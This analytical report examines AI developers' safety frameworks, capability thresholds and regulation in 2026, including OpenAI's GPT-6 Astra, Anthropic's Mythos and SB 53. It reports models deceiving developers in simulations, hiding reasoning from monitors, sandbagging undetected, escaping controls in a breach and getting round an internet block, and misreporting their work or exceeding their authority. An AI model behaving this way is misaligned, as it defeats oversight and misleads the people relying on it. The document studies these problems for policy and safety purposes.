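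The break-in may also have changed how OpenAI interpreted Astra's test results. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do. A company that has just made that mistake is likely to be slower to rule out a dangerous ability. If so, the threshold and the accident both made OpenAI more cautious, and the same scores might have led to a less cautious finding in June.

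Anthropic reached a different conclusion that month. On 14 August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Six months earlier, it had dropped its commitment to pause, while OpenAI still had a Critical threshold. The difference between the companies is what one would expect if thresholds encourage caution, but the serious accident OpenAI had just had could also explain it.

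### How safe was Astra when it came out?

OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards itself and reported large improvements. Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking help to a small group of testers before offering it to more people who defend computer systems.

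However, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out forbidden attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). For example, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so it might have behaved differently outside one, but the institute still found the behaviour concerning.

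Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. To its credit, OpenAI made this public on the day of release.

No threshold in OpenAI's framework covered a model becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI sets High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it treats deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards as "research categories", for which it was still developing tests. The lack of a monitoring threshold was a serious gap because monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI relied on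 to release Astra.

### The framework that OpenAI is rewriting

OpenAI announced the revision of its framework 11 days after failing to rule out that a model had reached the Critical level, and 14 days before confirming that it had. A company invites suspicion when it rewrites its rules as a model reaches their limits. OpenAI says the framework needs revising because it does not adequately cover training and internal use, where the Hugging Face break-in happened. Constantin notes that most of the framework's text dates from December 2023.

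OpenAI applied the old definition on 1 September and declared that Astra met it, so it did not use the revision to avoid the finding. It does not seem to have published a new framework by early December 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still uses the High and Critical levels. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May is a separate document about legal requirements, and it describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the new framework would have required more or less of Astra until it is published.

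### GPT-6.1 Astra and its missing pass mark

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue a task without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

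OpenAI had published a good deal about its alignment tests, but apparently not the scores needed to pass them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of whether a model respects security limits and stays within its authority, and mentions "blocking" tests that a model must pass before OpenAI's staff can use it widely. On 22 September, six days before the cancellation, OpenAI added a note to the card that it had updated some of the alignment tests, along with GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. Outsiders therefore knew roughly what OpenAI was testing and how the previous model had done. Jain's published remarks did not include GPT-6.1's scores or the scores it would have needed.

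OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, does not fit very well with the guess that the company's rule was to release nothing worse aligned than the model before it. OpenAI reported in November that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Like GPT-6.1's problem, this is a failure to be open with users about work the model has done, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The problem may have been much milder than in GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may have weighed it against improvements elsewhere or lowered the bar. Without a pass mark, nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

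OpenAI also had reasons to cancel that had little to do with severe risks. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that chief executive Sam Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its work is a bad product as well as a safety problem. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, so cancelling would not waste all its work.

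The company was also under unusual pressure. On 20 September, another of its models had got around a block on internet access during training and contacted a public chatbot. A monitor flagged this after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused the training and testing of its most capable models. A few weeks later, releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its authority would have been hard to defend.

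Cancelling still hurt OpenAI. Jackson points out that it came a day before the company's annual conference for software developers and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release even when no strict public threshold requires it. It also leaves the public depending on OpenAI's judgement, which is Jackson's main objection.

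### Mythos Preview without a cyber threshold

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's policy at the time had no formal threshold for hacking, so it made this decision outside its system of thresholds.

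The danger was probably real, though outsiders disagreed about its size. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic may also have feared the blame for a large cyberattack. A restricted launch can also bring commercial benefits, since it advertises how powerful a model is and limits demand for a model that may be expensive to run.

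Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all keep their most capable hacking tools out of general release and offer them to vetted users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, so a threshold was evidently not necessary for this kind of caution. The companies may have copied one another, or each may have seen that a model able to break into well-defended systems would cause trouble for its maker.

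In June, about two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI likewise released Astra to the general public once it had safeguards it trusted, but its framework had stated beforehand that a model with these abilities would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no such condition for hacking, so critics could not have accused it of breaking the policy if it had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

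### Safeguards without delay

A developer can build safeguards while it is still training the model, so a threshold delays the release only if the safeguards take longer to finish than the model, and then only by the difference. Suppose a model will be ready in eight months. If the required filters take six months, the threshold causes no delay, although the model may come out with protections it would otherwise have lacked. If the required security takes three years, the developer has to delay the release by 28 months.

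Delay is therefore a poor measure of whether a threshold works, because a well-prepared developer would never have to delay a release, and neither would one that ignored its framework. Which safeguards a model had at release, and when the developer started work on them, are more informative. In this sense, OpenAI had been preparing for Astra since February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity (critics dispute whether that release met the framework's own conditions). It then strengthened its safeguards against hacking with each launch. By August it only had to extend an existing system, so it could finish in under a month.

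The same reasoning suggests that thresholds will fail when safeguards would take years longer to develop than the model. The developer then has to accept a ruinous delay, interpret its test results favourably or change its framework. Anthropic faced this choice with ASL-4 and changed its framework. Astra was a much easier test of OpenAI's commitment because the company could meet its framework's requirements in a few weeks.

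A developer that delayed a release for a long time would also lose customers to less careful rivals. In late November, OpenAI proposed that all the leading developers should have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability, partly so that cautious companies do not lose business. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report, adds that the first requirement would be to show that people can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. OpenAI itself might find this hard, because GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests.

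## How do regulators' incentives differ, and what does legal enforcement change?

OpenAI alone decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough and that GPT-6.1 Astra was not honest enough to release. A regulator would not lose customers by blocking a release, but it would have its own incentives to decide badly. So far, American governments have mostly left these decisions to developers. Developers do not need approval from any American regulator to release a model, and California's main AI safety law requires large developers to follow frameworks they write themselves.

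### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone deciding whether to release a model can err by releasing a dangerous one or blocking a safe one. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and *B* the loss from blocking a safe one. Releasing the model is the better choice when *pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*, or *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

| Who bears the loss | Blocking a safe model (*B*) | Releasing a dangerous model (*H*) | Release if the chance of danger is below |
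|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The developer | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| A regulator | 2 | 90 | 2% |

When a safe model stays off the market, the developer loses only half of what society loses, because the other half of the benefit would have gone to users. It bears an even smaller share of the harm from a dangerous model, since most of the victims are other people and a company cannot lose more than it is worth. The regulator loses by being blamed, and the public would blame it for a disaster, but few people would notice that a useful product had arrived a year late. As a result, the developer releases a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous, which society should block, while the regulator blocks a model with a 5% chance, which society should release.

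A regulator can also be too lenient. If a disaster would do society 9,900 units of harm, the right cut-off is 1%, but a regulator that still loses only 90 units would set a looser one. Officials can lose their jobs and reputations over a catastrophe, but those losses do not keep growing with the number of victims.

### What happened with drug approval

In 1962 the United States tightened its drug laws after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. Drugmakers now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would let them sell it. The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drug compounds fell from about 40 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70. He attributed nearly all of the decline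 to the law, and estimated that patients lost more by going without new drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones. Critics pointed out that new drugs also became scarcer in other countries, and that a count of compounds doesn't show how many were medically important.

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that much of the FDA's power comes from its reputation for protecting the public. Approving a dangerous drug damages that reputation, and withdrawing the drug later means admitting the mistake. But the FDA also responds to people who complain about waiting. In a 2002 study, Carpenter found that it approved drugs faster when the disease had a wealthy patient organisation and more press coverage.

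Reviewers can also respond badly to strict targets. In 1992 Congress introduced deadlines for the FDA's drug reviews and fees from drug companies to pay for more reviewers. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that approvals bunched in the two months before the deadline, and that drugs approved in those months were more likely than others to be withdrawn or have other safety problems later. FDA officials disputed some of the data. If the findings are right, the deadline led reviewers to approve some drugs before they had resolved their doubts.

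An AI regulator would probably hear far more complaints about delay than the FDA did in the 1960s, because developers are rich, their customers can see rival products improving, and journalists cover every major release. Those complaints would make the excessive caution Peltzman described less likely, though this is an inference from drug approval, since no AI regulator has a comparable record.

Visible harm can still make officials cautious in a way that reduces safety. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states demanded that OpenAI stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it ran them responsibly. The demand was understandable, since such a test had just led to an attack on another company, but OpenAI needs such tests to find out whether a model has reached its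 Critical level for cybersecurity. Without them, it would have known less about how dangerous Astra was.

### What makes regulators lenient

Regulators depend on developers for information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's AI safety law, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own risk management partly because they have much of the expertise. People with this expertise also move between companies, research groups and government. Since working on that report, one of its 13 authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives AI incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, though they don't show that anyone's judgement was biased. An official who may later want a job at a developer has a reason not to antagonise it.

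Companies also influence the rules directly. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. An earlier draft, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, would have required developers to have outside auditors check every year from 2030 whether they were following their own safety protocols. The final law instead requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

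Companies sometimes lobby for stricter rules. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Among other things, it wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, which OpenAI was itself adding after the Hugging Face break-in. The proposal may have been sincere, but a company also gains when the law makes its rivals spend money on a safeguard it has already decided to adopt.

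California has a financial interest in the industry too. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. This money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state sued OpenAI despite this interest.

Competition between countries adds to the pressure, because a government that delays its own companies may fear that foreign ones will overtake them. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order intended to secure American dominance in AI. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's briefing.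 A regulator under this kind of pressure loses more by blocking a safe model. If that loss rises from 2 to 30 in the example, the regulator approves models with up to a 25% chance of being dangerous, which is almost as high as the developer's own cut-off.

A regulator may favour large companies because of capture, political scientists' term for a regulator serving the industry it oversees. Carpenter showed in a 2004 model that an honest regulator may also approve established firms' products faster because it knows more about those firms. An AI regulator might likewise trust Anthropic or OpenAI sooner than a new company, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether this was due to familiarity or influence.

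### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now refer to developers' safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is legally binding.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Obligations from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
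| Who sets the capability thresholds? | The developer | The developer | The developer, under the code's rules |
| Must the developer follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

California's *SB 53* (2025) places its strictest requirements on developers that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion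 of damage, in a single incident.

The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. It must also send summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, but it has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek the fines.

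SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but defines them narrowly. Most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in might not qualify, although it was one of the most serious AI incidents of the year.

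New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to implement, publish and follow similar frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill was not specific enough, and the final version follows California's approach. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the law gives the state's financial services department broad powers to write and enforce rules. New York could therefore tighten its requirements without passing another law.

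The EU gives its regulator the most power. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the code must define measurable levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, and they must not go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable. They must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model and, as Zhu notes, every update to their frameworks. Under the AI Act, the Commission can test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Developers still write their own thresholds, but the Commission does not have to accept their judgement that the risk is low.

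### When the law enforces the developer's own words

Under SB 53, a developer that makes a precise promise can face more legal risk than a less safe developer that makes a vague one. Suppose one developer promises that its safeguards against biological misuse will let through fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and they let through 6%. Another promises "adequate" safeguards, and they let through 20%. The first developer has broken its framework, while the second can argue that it has complied.

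xAI's dishonesty limit shows how this could work in practice. When Grok Code Fast 1 missed the limit in August 2025, SB 53 was not yet in force. The same result in early 2026 could have been evidence of a violation, although xAI might have relied on its exception for models whose benefits outweighed their risks. Since June 2026, the company's framework has rested on an "overall judgment", which no single score can contradict.

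The fine alone is too small to explain much of this. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a company covered by these rules, earns $1 million in about 18 hours. A court could find many violations, but the law does not specify how to count them. An investigation, a public trial and the attention of other regulators would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

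Vague wording does not fully protect a developer. A statement can be misleading without being false, and courts often interpret unclear contracts against whoever drafted them, though a California court might not treat a safety framework the same way. The first public accusation under the law concerned this kind of wording.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The company treated the model as High capability in cybersecurity, although the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* acknowledges that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached this level.

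OpenAI's framework requires stronger protection against misuse and theft for models rated High. The disputed clause also requires safeguards against misalignment when the company uses such a model on a large scale internally. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the clause as applying to any model rated High in cybersecurity. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and therefore broken its own framework and SB 53.

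OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the meaning in the system card (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). According to the card, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has High cyber abilities "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was using substitutes.

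The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not show the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him.

Even if OpenAI read the clause correctly, it applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity without proof that the model had reached that threshold, but as lacking long-range autonomy because tests had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had required itself to rule out long-range autonomy too, it might have needed the disputed safeguards under either reading.

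The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but could not comment on any investigation or confirm whether one existed. No official finding on the allegation appears to have become public by early December 2026. That leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law, and whether a developer can settle the meaning of its framework in a system card published with the model.

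The argument resumed after the Hugging Face break-in in July, when OpenAI models reportedly worked independently for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asking where the safeguards were, now that the models clearly had long-range autonomy. The break-in involved different models, so it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

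Johnston also thought the models had reached the Critical level, but he conceded that the wording was open to dispute. The definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether those used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models had met the threshold.

In February, SB 53 allowed a watchdog to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, rather than only of breaking a promise. OpenAI responded by explaining specifically what it thought the promise meant, but the law gave outsiders no way to force a decision on whose reading was right.

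### Anthropic's separate compliance document

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. This separation lets Anthropic set ambitious goals in the policy without necessarily making each one a legal requirement under SB 53.

The separation has a reasonable purpose, since lawyers need precise duties that the company can fulfil, while safety researchers may want to state goals that it might miss. If every goal became a legal duty, Anthropic would have a strong reason to drop the difficult ones. But an outsider who reads a promise in the better-known policy may wrongly assume that California can enforce it. For example, SB 53's duty to justify material changes may not have applied when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from the policy in February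 2026.

The compliance document is also harder to track over time. Zhu found that its changelog listed four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic had removed the first three from the website where it had published them. Readers therefore cannot check Anthropic's description of the changes against the earlier texts. The framework's promise of a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update closely follows SB 53, which does not require developers to keep old versions online.

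OpenAI published its own document about legal requirements, the Frontier Governance Framework, three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The dispute may have prompted OpenAI to separate its legal duties from its older promises. But OpenAI also had to prepare for European and New York rules, and may have published the document for that reason alone.

### Broken promises and consumer protection

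Consumer-protection law prohibits deceptive statements wherever they appear, so it still applies to a company that publishes a separate compliance document. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, in an inquiry it began that summer. The FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

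The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking a promise in its safety framework. To prove deception, it would normally have to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. A safety promise might meet that test if it led customers to choose a company's chatbot, but few customers have read a framework. The FTC often settles such cases by having the company agree to a binding order, with fines for violations. A voluntary promise could then become a legal duty that the FTC monitors.

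California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. It seeks court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct and, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesman said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

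### Honesty, silence or narrower promises?

Liability for false statements encourages honesty, but liability for breaking the promise itself can discourage it. In the earlier reporting example, admitting a failure did 100 units of damage to a developer, and a denial that was exposed did 400. Now suppose the developer has released a model in breach of its framework. The table adds legal penalties of 100 units each.

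| Legal penalties | Cost of admitting the breach | Cost if someone exposes a denial | Denial pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 400 | 25% |
| For lying | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| For breaking the promise | 200 | 500 | 40% |
| For each | 200 | 600 | 33% |

If the law penalises both a breach and lying about it, the penalty for lying has to be more than three times the penalty for the breach before honesty becomes more attractive than it was without the law. SB 53 sets the same maximum penalty for both. But it makes exposure more likely by protecting safety staff who report violations and requiring developers to keep the original text of any redactions for five years. If the chance of exposure rises from 20% to 40%, honesty becomes the better choice despite the added penalties. A developer that fails a test can also avoid liability without lying, because failing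 is not a violation if the developer then adds the safeguards its framework requires.

The complaint in the California case cites OpenAI's admission that its AI agents got out of its control in more than 80 cases during tests. The public might never have learned this without a legal investigation. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. If that is true, the most likely explanation is ordinary legal caution, since the attorney general quoted the company's admission in the lawsuit. Other developers may conclude that volunteering less is safer, though there is no evidence yet that they have.

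Promises can also get narrower. At the White House on 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a joint commitment to have internal controls and outside audits. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the FTC might be able to punish companies that break it. But most of the commitments are worded as things the companies "believe" each company "should" do. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former member of the US government's foreign investment committee objects that such words are "unfalsifiable". The drafters may have chosen this wording to avoid liability, or because the companies could not agree on anything firmer.

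Zhu's data do not show that the law made frameworks weaker, since the share of changed commitments that developers weakened, removed or relocated was slightly lower in 2026 than before. The law did not clearly make developers more open either. The share of changes that they failed to fully identify rose from 60% before 2026 to 67% in 2026. These comparisons are crude because the companies differ between the two periods and SB 53 may not cover all of them. The comparisons would also not detect a developer that kept its voluntary policy unchanged and wrote a narrower document for the regulator.

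The theory and this limited record suggest that, as long as developers write their own safety promises, liability will push them to narrow those promises more than to lie. A developer can narrow its framework legally, openly and before anything goes wrong, but lying becomes riskier once a regulator can demand documents. This is an inference from less than a year of enforcement, and no court has ruled on a safety framework.

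California may remove part of that choice. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations in November for the state, instead of the companies, to set baseline safety standards. Developers would have to submit their models to independent testing during training and before release, and the state could order a dangerous model shut down immediately in an emergency. The recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their tests, much as the 1962 drug law followed thalidomide.

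A developer could not avoid a state standard by rewriting its own framework, though it could lobby for a weaker one. State officials would have to decide what counts as safe enough. They would have less information than the developers and would be blamed more for a disaster than for a delay. If they set a standard wrongly, every developer in California would have to follow it.

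## Which designs keep thresholds clear and make them harder to game?

Developers and regulators could write thresholds that are harder to game than most of those in use today, but each remedy addresses a particular weakness. For example, a safety margin makes it harder for a model that should fail to pass by luck, but it doesn't stop a developer from rewriting the rule later.

### Leaving a safety margin

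In the earlier example of a 100-question test with a limit of 50%, a model with a true failure rate of 55% passed by luck about 16% of the time. A stricter pass mark reduces that chance. About 42% is a natural choice, because a model with a true rate of 50% would score below it only about one time in 20. The model with a true rate of 55% would then pass less than 1% of the time.

The stricter test also fails more acceptable models. One with a true rate of 45% would fail about three times in four. A longer test can give the same one-in-20 protection with a much smaller margin.

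| Questions | Pass mark | Model at 55% passes | Model at 45% fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 100 | 42% | Under 1% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 47.4% | Almost never | 6% |

If long tests are expensive, testers could start with 100 questions and give a fresh 1,000-question test to any model that scores between 42% and 58%. Only the second result would count for those models. The model at 45% would then pass about 95% of the time, and the model at 55% would still pass less than 1% of the time. The range must cover scores on both sides of the limit, because retesting only the narrow failures would repeat New York's mistake with its exams.

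Because MASK has 1,000 questions, xAI could have set the highest passing score at 47.4%. Grok 4.1, which scored 49% with reasoning, would then have failed, and Grok 4 Fast, which scored 47%, would have narrowly passed.

A margin also makes rerunning a test less useful to the developer of a bad model. With a pass mark of 42% on 100 questions, a developer who reported the best of five runs would get the model at 55% through about 2% of the time, compared with 57% without the margin. But the developer of the model at 45% now has a reason to cheat, since reporting the best of five runs would raise its chance of passing from 27% to about 80%.

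Some frameworks already have a looser kind of margin. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds come before its main ones, and *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a rule that company councils must review the response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, puts "pre-hazard" thresholds before the hazardous ones and starts with tests that take little effort. These margins last only as long as the developer chooses to keep them. Anthropic dropped its numerical margin in 2024, and DeepMind now suggests that it may move an alert threshold after a model reaches it.

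### Fixing the test in advance

A developer that can change the test after seeing the first result will often find a version that its model passes. It would have much less freedom to do this if it had to publish a plan before testing. The plan would list the model version, prompts, tools, scoring method and number of runs, and how the developer will combine the results. The developer would then have to report every run, including any it believes went wrong.

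The rule for combining runs strongly affects whether a model passes. If the developer must average its five runs instead of choosing the best, the model at 55% passes a limit of 50% only about 1% of the time. For a dangerous-capability test, the plan should count the highest score, because an attacker will keep trying until something works.

The evidence for fixing tests in advance comes from medicine and economics, where a complete analysis plan seems to help more than registration alone. Details matter for AI tests too. A short instruction to be truthful cut Grok 4 Fast's dishonesty rate by 26 points, so a developer that promised to "run MASK" without specifying the prompt could still change the result substantially through its choice of prompt.

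Outsiders also need to know that no test runs are missing. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended keeping transcripts of AI agents' activity in write-once storage, which nobody can edit afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI wanted the transcripts to investigate incidents, but the same kind of log would let an auditor count test runs.

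*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that developers hand their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them and share the results while keeping the questions secret. Until such organisations exist, developers could agree on one way to run public benchmarks and sign a joint report of the scores. The proposal's precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because a good rating attracts buyers. AI developers may be less keen, since few customers choose a chatbot based on its results in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as virology.

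With a fixed plan, developers can prepare for tests they know about, as Volkswagen did, and testers may notice a new danger that the plan left out. One way to handle this is to allow extra tests but count them only against a release, so a model that fails a planned test cannot make up for it by passing a new one.

### Letting outsiders look inside

A plan does little to improve a test that the developer runs half-heartedly. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that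 this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic then announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and a month later OpenAI named four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of these arrangements differ widely.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
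|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
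| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Its own findings, except results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

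METR has the best access at Anthropic. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access", but the company's assessors got much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.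 Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

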